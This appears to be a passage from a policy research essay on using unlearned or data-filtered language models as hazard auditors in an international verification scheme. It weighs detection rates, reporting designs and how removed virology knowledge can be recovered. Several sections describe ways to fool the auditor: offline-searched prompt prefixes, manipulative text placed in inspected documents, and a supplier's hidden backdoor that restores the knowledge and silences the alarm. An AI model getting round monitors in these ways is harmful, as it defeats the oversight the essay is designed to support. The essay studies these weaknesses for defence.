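Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when hazards are rare. The following figures are assumptions. Of the 100,000 transcripts, 100 are hazardous. The detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900, so it raises 95 true alarms and 999 false ones. The share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 999} \approx 9\% .$$

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector would wrongly flag about 100 harmless transcripts, and 95 of its 195 flags, or 49%, would be correct. For 90% of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about 11 harmless transcripts, a rate of roughly 0.01%.

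A detector whose flags are right 9% of the time can still save a lot of work. Human reviewers would read 1,094 transcripts instead of 100,000 and find 95 of the 100 hazardous ones. At ten minutes each, that is about 180 hours of reading instead of nearly 17,000. But the reading grows with the number of transcripts, and Cankaya expects a verification system to screen millions of workloads a day. Each million would produce about 10,000 false alarms at a 1% false-alarm rate, and about 1,000 at 0.1%.

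The 1% is an average over all harmless transcripts, and an RMU alarm's false positives would cluster in virology. If 2,000 of the harmless transcripts concerned ordinary virology, and the alarm flagged all of those but no other harmless ones, only 95 of its 2,095 flags (4.5%) would be correct. The same auditor would therefore get more false positives at a developer whose customers make vaccines than at one whose customers mostly write software.

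A low false-alarm rate is harder to achieve on long transcripts. If a transcript has 20 blocks and the detector flags it whenever any block looks hazardous, a 1% false-alarm rate per transcript requires a rate of about 0.05% per block, assuming that false alarms on different blocks are independent.

The assumed detector is also much better than the hazard probes researchers have tested on ordinary models. If the scores of hazardous and harmless transcripts follow normal distributions with equal spread, catching 95% of hazardous transcripts at a 1% false-alarm rate requires an AUC of about 0.998. Tsatsos's probes for harmful requests reached about 0.9.

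With an AUC of 0.90, about 14 of the 100 hazardous transcripts would rank in the top 200, and about 30 in the top 1,000. A random sample of 200 would contain 0.2 on average, so the ranking would help the experts a great deal, but most of the hazardous transcripts would still go unread.

### Reporting a finding

An RMU auditor could summarize harmless transcripts well, but it would have trouble reporting hazardous ones because it becomes incoherent on hazardous material. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the RMU version of Yi-34B replied clearly to a question about methods of grouping data, but when asked a hazardous question about plague, it produced broken fragments and repeated the word "Answer".

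The gibberish could serve as the alarm, but it would be unreliable, because RMU models still reply normally to some hazardous questions. Gibberish can also have innocent causes, such as a corrupted file. In a system that allows "error" as an answer, the owners might dismiss an incoherent reply as a technical fault. Cankaya similarly argues that deterrence weakens if a cheater can pass off anomalies as malfunctions.

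It would be better to read the finding from the auditor's activations, using a simple program that outputs YES when the junk-direction detector or a hazard probe gives a high score. This fits the proposals that allow only a few fixed answers. It also suits Cankaya's design, in which at least three computer clusters from different suppliers each run the inspection and the system compares their outputs before releasing anything.

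A score doesn't show why data was flagged, but if the program scores each block separately, it can identify the block that triggered the alarm. Cankaya suggests that in a dispute the program could output only hashes of the offending data. A hash is a short code computed from a record. The developer could use it to find the record, while the other government would learn only that the record exists.

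A second model could write a fuller report, but to explain why a transcript is dangerous it would need the knowledge removed from the first. The two governments would then have to trust that model instead. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes running a language model in secure hardware for parties that distrust each other, with a separate monitor that paraphrases any output that seems to reveal sensitive input. A similar monitor could keep hazardous details and trade secrets out of an audit report, but it couldn't supply an explanation that the auditor was unable to write.

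### Supplying reference material during the inspection

The owners might replace some of the missing knowledge by giving the auditor documents to read during each inspection. Rules would be the safest kind of document. Barez and colleagues note that language models prompted with legal rules or social norms can filter content without any change to their weights. The two governments could supply their agreement, a list of the viruses it covers and descriptions of permitted research. These documents might help an auditor tell a permitted vaccine study from a forbidden project, at little risk.

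The auditor would need technical papers to judge a plan, and supplying them partly defeats the purpose of unlearning. While the papers are in the facility, anyone who can read the auditor's input can get the hazardous information directly from them, and anyone who can question the auditor could ask it to explain them. The arrangement would still have some value, because the owners could record who opened the papers and delete them after each inspection, which they can't do with knowledge stored in weights. But their security would then depend on controlling access to the papers.

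Giving an RMU auditor a paper about viruses to read with the transcript might not work. The paper would set off the same disruption as a hazardous transcript, so the auditor probably couldn't use what it had read. Because of this disruption, a detector that averaged over the whole input might also flag every transcript, and one that scored only the transcript could still pick up the paper's effects on later tokens. A model trained on filtered data wouldn't have this problem.

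The choice of documents could also affect the result. *Audit tools of the trade* reports that how well an automated auditor draws out a model's behaviour can depend on the context it is given. The two governments would therefore have to agree on the reference material, just as the parties would agree on the prompt in the proposal by Shumailov and colleagues.

### Whether topic flags are enough

One view is that an auditor only has to tell people where to look. In a separate sketch about oversight of public institutions, Forethought proposes that AI systems flag possible irregularities and people review the most important ones. Most of the data would never need human review, and the AI wouldn't have to be infallible. Barez and colleagues similarly say that identifying harmful knowledge in context may need substantial human oversight.

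Cankaya adds an argument from deterrence. A state that wants to cheat in secret fails if even one check exposes it, so the system doesn't need to catch every violation. If a share $p$ of transcripts are violations, inspectors sample $n$ of them, and the detector catches each violation with probability $d$, then

$$P(\text{at least one caught}) = 1 - (1 - p\,d)^n .$$

With $p = 0.1\%$ and $n = 3{,}000$, the probability of finding at least one violation is 94% for a detector that catches 95% of violations and 78% for one that catches only half. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the same sample would also produce about 30 false alarms, so a flag alone would not prove a violation.

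Others argue that the difficult cases are the important ones, and that detecting them takes expertise. The formula assumes that the detector has the same independent chance $d$ of catching each violation. But a developer that found a disguise that worked could use it on every transcript. That would bring $d$ close to zero, and a larger sample wouldn't help much. Human review wouldn't help either, because the reviewers see only what the auditor flags.

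The developer could look for such a disguise in private. Shumailov and colleagues warn that adversaries can construct misleading inputs offline when the model is open. A jointly built auditor could carry the same risk, since each government might hold a copy.

Human review can also expose confidential information, which the workload figures don't measure. In the first example, 999 of the 1,094 flagged transcripts are harmless, and many would contain customers' data or trade secrets. Letting the other government's experts read them would cause much of the exposure that an AI inspector was supposed to prevent. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree in advance on a procedure that discloses more at each stage of an investigation. For instance, the developer might first explain a flagged record privately to the auditor, and human experts would read it only if the explanation failed.

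Topic flags look adequate for finding careless violations, or the work of individual users who haven't tried to hide it. The argument that an auditor needs expertise seems stronger when a government deliberately conceals a programme. Even then, unlearning may not be the reason the auditor fails, because the original model might miss the same disguised transcripts. A fair measure of how much unlearning harms detection is how many more transcripts the unlearned model misses than the original.

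The two governments could also make the rule easier to audit by banning all virology on certain general-purpose models and moving legitimate research to a few separately supervised ones. A transcript about a vaccine would then be a violation on the general-purpose models, so an auditor could rely mostly on a topic flag to detect violations. However, doctors and vaccine researchers could no longer use those models for virology.

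## Analysis of who could recover the knowledge from an auditor

Whether the hazardous knowledge left in an auditor makes it unsafe depends on who has access to it and what kind. Anyone who holds an RMU model's weights can restore most of its lost biology answers by training it on ten unrelated texts, but someone who sees only a YES or NO from the model can't train it. In the two governments' facility, an inspected developer might see only verdicts, while staff might be able to type prompts, technicians might work with the activations, and the teams that built the auditor might keep copies of its weights. The recovery figures below come from unlearned models that weren't being used as auditors, so applying them to an auditor is an inference.

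### Four levels of access

| Access | Recovery on the RMU version of Zephyr-7B (biology) | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing only a verdict | No measurement | Few possible answers and a cap on submissions |
| Prompting the model | 70% of the gap, using prompts found with the help of the weights | A fixed prompt and no free text in the output |
| Reading or altering activations | Almost nothing with linear probes, all of the gap with ablation | A sealed program that releases only a flag |
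| Holding or fine-tuning the weights | 92% of the gap after training on ten texts | No copies outside the facility, or a model that never learned the material |

One of Cankaya's two proposed inspectors can return only four answers, so each of its verdicts reveals at most $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of information. A thousand submissions would reveal at most 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes, which is about three sentences of plain text. A topic flag would leak much less biology, because it depends on a document's subject and not on whether its claims are right. A more realistic misuse is for a developer to submit disguised documents until one passes. A cap on submissions would limit both problems.

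Prompting is more dangerous, although rewording the questions alone barely affects an RMU model. Łucki and colleagues note that other researchers recovered only moderate amounts of knowledge by prompting without access to the weights. Łucki and colleagues instead used the weights to search for text that, placed before a question, keeps the model from recognising the question as hazardous. This raised the RMU model's biology score from 29.9% to 53.9%, and the same approach recovered 47% of the gap for NPO and 58% for refusal training. The search used only six questions, but the resulting text worked across the benchmark. Finding such text requires a copy of the model, but a government that has one could search in private and pass the result to someone at the facility, who would need only to include it in a prompt.

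The score of 53.9% probably overstates how much biology knowledge the model recovered. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions. A prompt that only let the model read the options normally again could therefore raise its score considerably. This can't fully explain the scores above 60% reached through ablation and fine-tuning. Łucki and colleagues also found that some of their prompts made the model fluent again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident.

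The auditor's owners could use a fixed prompt and allow only a few answers, such as YES or NO, so that users would see only its verdicts. An inspected document could still contain text meant to manipulate the auditor. That text couldn't extract any knowledge through a YES or NO, but it might keep the auditor from flagging a hazard.

The table shows that reading activations and altering them give very different results. Łucki and colleagues assumed an attacker who can change the activations and weights, so the ablation results matter for an auditor only if someone can interfere with it while it runs. Running the auditor as a sealed program that releases only a flag would prevent this interference.

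But each government would want its own engineers to examine the auditor before trusting it, and an engineer who can examine the activations freely may also be able to alter them. Barez and colleagues list audit protocols with different levels of model access as one of the essential components of unlearning. As a compromise, both governments could agree on a set of tests, run them inside the facility, and release only the results.

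An attacker who holds the weights has every other kind of access and can also fine-tune the model. In outside tests, methods designed to resist fine-tuning have delayed recovery of the knowledge by at most several hundred steps. The obvious safeguard is to unlearn the model inside the facility and let no copy leave. If a copy does leave, nothing can limit what its holder does with it, and the only knowledge still protected is what the weights never contained.

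### What recovery would add

Recovered knowledge matters only as far as it exceeds what the attacker could get elsewhere:

$$\text{added knowledge} = \max(0,\ K_{\text{recovered}} - K_{\text{elsewhere}}) .$$

In the published experiments, an attacker would gain almost nothing by recovering virology knowledge from the unlearned model. Ablation only brought the RMU version of Zephyr-7B back to the level of the original, and anyone can download the original or a stronger model such as Yi-34B. Zephyr is a convenient test case, and the danger of an auditor depends on which model it is built from.

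Much of the knowledge is also in the scientific literature, since the WMDP biology questions come from research papers. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find hazardous information for a model, a person could use the tool directly. Likewise, an attacker who fine-tunes an auditor on hazardous papers must already have the papers. A strong model could still help with finding, combining and applying the facts, which multiple-choice scores don't measure.

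The answer changes if the auditor derives from a frontier model whose weights are private, because the auditor might know or be able to explain things that no open model can. O'Brien and colleagues note that by 2025 Anthropic couldn't rule out that its Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain or produce weapons of this type. They estimate that open models lag closed ones by six to twelve months. If so, recovering the knowledge would add most when the auditor is new, and less as open models catch up.

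One precaution would be to build the auditor from a model that is no better than the best open models. Recovering its hazardous knowledge would then add little to what those models already provide, though the auditor would be weaker at inspecting the newest systems. This precaution could become less effective if the agreement led developers everywhere to stop training on material about enhancing pathogens. Later open models would then know less about the subject, and an auditor derived from an older model could remain one of the better sources of that knowledge.

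The two governments also wouldn't gain equally. The one that supplied the original model already has everything in it. The other would gain the hazardous knowledge and, if it took the weights, a frontier model for every other purpose. So the supplier would have to guard the auditor's weights closely however well the unlearning worked. A small group without its own virologists might benefit most from a model that explains the methods, but it would also have the hardest time getting access.

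Barez and colleagues' point about combinations of harmless knowledge also applies here. If a frontier auditor could rebuild a removed capability from the knowledge it had kept, an attacker might not need to recover what was removed. Experiments on models with 7 billion parameters provide little evidence about whether a frontier auditor could do this.

### Whether the useful and dangerous residue can be separated

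It is much easier to tell from an RMU model that a text is hazardous than to extract the answer to a hazardous question. A program that measures only how scrambled the activations are at one layer would reveal something about the text's subject but almost nothing about the answers. This suggests that an auditor could offer detection without also allowing recovery, as long as nobody using the program has direct access to the model.

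Models that never had the answers provide better evidence that recognition doesn't require them. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical content out of the training text for models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They used medicine because models of this size are too weak to show real dangerous capabilities. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Yet linear probes on the filtered models distinguished medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as probes on an unfiltered model, and the difference shrank as the models grew.

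The same probes struggled to tell text about neurology from text about infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that a filtered model mostly separates text like its training data from other text. That would be enough to flag a topic but probably not to make distinctions within virology. Medicine is also much broader than hazardous biology, so the result may not hold for a narrower filter that leaves ordinary virology in the training data.

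The fine-tuning results are evidence against separation within the model, because they show that the same file contains both the weights that produce the alarm and the weights that hold the answers. Anyone who copies the model to get the detector also gets the answers.

RMU also uses the same vector to raise the alarm and to block the answers, so text that keeps the model from recognising a hazard would both prevent the alarm and make the knowledge accessible. A separate detector wouldn't have this weakness.

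### Designs that leave less to recover

Having the auditor release only a flag should protect the knowledge from people who submit documents or read reports, but not from someone who steals a copy of the model, because the weights are unchanged. The complete system is still a proposal.

Another proposal is to keep only the layers up to the detector. In the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, the junk appears in the output of layer 7, while the original model's answers become readable only at layer 19 of 32. The owners could delete everything after layer 7, about three quarters of the model, and still measure the junk in that layer's output. The shortened model couldn't write text, and a thief couldn't restore the original model's answers by ablation, because the layers that produce them would be gone.

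Some hazardous facts might still be stored in the early layers, and a thief could try to recover them by attaching new layers and training the result. To find out how much this would recover, researchers could attach the same new layers to a shortened RMU model and to a shortened data-filtered model, train both on unrelated text, and compare their answers. Shortening the model might also weaken detection, because Tsatsos's probes for harmful requests worked best in later layers, and some of the finer distinctions could be lost. The shortened auditor also couldn't summarise transcripts or answer questions about them.

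A small separate classifier avoids most of these problems. Researchers have tested such classifiers for filtering training data, though not for auditing. The simplest is a list of words. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers in the WMDP biology forget set, which produced a list of 6,178. The classifier flags any document that contains at least two of them. In tests it caught 98% of the documents on hazardous topics. Its precision on documents derived from the WMDP collections was 58%, which implies that it also flagged about 54% of the harmless ones, many of them general biology papers. On ordinary web text it flagged 8.4% of documents. At that rate, it would flag about 8,400 of the two governments' 100,000 transcripts.

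A trained classifier can be more selective. Rathi and Radford built one for medical text on a model of only 224 million parameters. On web documents it reached an F1 score of 0.94, where F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of medical documents caught, and 1 is perfect. They also tested a base model whose training text was half medical research papers. The extra medical text evidently made little difference to how well the classifier recognised the subject, since F1 for labelling individual tokens went from 0.830 to 0.834 on one test set and from 0.880 to 0.877 on another.

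These results make it hard to justify using a large unlearned model only to flag hazardous topics. A thief who stole a small classifier would get no text generator and probably few usable facts. The hazardous papers used to train the classifier would be a more valuable target, so its owners would have to secure or delete them. The case for an unlearned model depends on harder tasks, such as following a disguised project across many transcripts, which nobody has yet shown that an unlearned model can do.

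### Starting from a data-filtered model

If the auditor needs to be a capable language model, its owners could start from one that never trained on the hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested how well this protects a model by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. Their strict filter removed every document with two or more terms from a word list. A more lenient version used a small trained classifier to check those documents and restore the ones that looked harmless. Filtering increased the computation required by less than 1%.

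The team excluded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, so that guesswork wouldn't hide the effect. On the remaining questions, the strict filter lowered accuracy from 43.0% to 35.4%. When the model had to score each answer without seeing the other options, the filter lowered accuracy from 36.3% to 24.4%, about the level of guessing. Accuracy on MMLU fell only from 44.9% to 43.2%.

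The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on the WMDP forget set for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Training on Wikipedia articles, which is enough to undo many unlearning methods, didn't raise their biology scores. One would expect this if filtering had kept the knowledge out of the weights.

Filtering gave less protection when someone supplied the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers on hazardous topics, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text much as RMU does, prevented this. But no model resisted fine-tuning combined with the abstracts.

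This weakness is partly an advantage for an auditor, because a filtered model could use reference papers that its owners supplied during an inspection.

Later work suggests that filtering protects less than these step counts imply. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that undoing the effect of the Deep Ignorance filter by fine-tuning would cost less than $100 in computing, if the attacker already had suitable texts. They also removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for about $80 even in the largest model, with 3 billion parameters.

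O'Brien and colleagues expect the main obstacle to be gathering the texts rather than the computing. Even WMDP, a fairly harmless proxy, was expensive to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material might be harder to put together. This would slow a small group more than a government. But the auditor's owners would have gathered such texts to design the filter, so a thief might steal both the texts and the model.

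The size of filtering's advantage over unlearning also depends on the test. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical papers until the models predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. The document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as a model unlearned with RMU. A model trained with only the medical words and phrases hidden, rather than whole documents removed, needed 13 times as many. Both figures are for medicine, and predicting medical text as well as a small model is an easy standard to meet.

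The amount of text can be small even when the ratio is large. The twentyfold gain over filtering that Glarou and Jaggi reported came to only 2.1 million tokens of medical text, roughly a few hundred research papers. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* reports that, over a few hundred training steps, the Deep Ignorance models' advantage can vanish or reverse depending on how the same model is represented in its weights.

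Filtering still has a clear advantage over RMU for an auditor, because training a filtered model on unrelated text doesn't bring the knowledge back. Its main drawback is that it must happen before training. O'Brien and colleagues' training runs were done under a contract worth $476,000, and the resulting models were weaker than other open models of their size. A filtered frontier auditor would cost far more unless a developer had already filtered the data for a model it was training anyway. Several frontier developers had reported filtering harmful content by 2025, but none gave precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked. An agreement could require them to disclose those details to the inspectors.

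It is also unclear how well a filtered model would detect hazards. The strict filter removes documents that contain two ordinary terms such as "coronaviruses" and "inactivated vaccine", so the model also sees much less harmless virology. O'Brien and colleagues released filtered and unfiltered versions, and researchers could compare hazard probes on them directly. A version with the more lenient filter would probably be the fairer test because that filter keeps more of the harmless material.

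### A hidden way to restore the knowledge

All of these comparisons assume that the auditor is what its supplier claims. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Forgetting to Forget* that a supplier can make a model look properly unlearned while leaving a hidden way to restore the knowledge, with both RMU and NPO. A government that received an auditor from its rival therefore could not rule out such a hidden route from a low WMDP score, or from signs of unlearning in the model's replies.

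Releasing only verdicts would keep the supplier from extracting text by this route. But in an RMU auditor, restoring the knowledge would probably remove the junk and therefore the alarm. The supplier might then be able to hide its violations by putting the secret signal into its transcripts. This is an inference from how RMU works, and Shang and colleagues did not test an alarm.

The two governments could reduce the risk by doing the unlearning together. They would agree on the original model, the code and the texts, and each would repeat the run and check that it got the same weights. RMU changes only three layers, so repeating it would take little compute compared with training a filtered model twice. They would still have to trust the original model, which one of them presumably supplied. For topic flags, each government could also train its own small classifier and run it beside the shared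 auditor, so that a hidden signal in one system wouldn't stop the others from flagging a topic.
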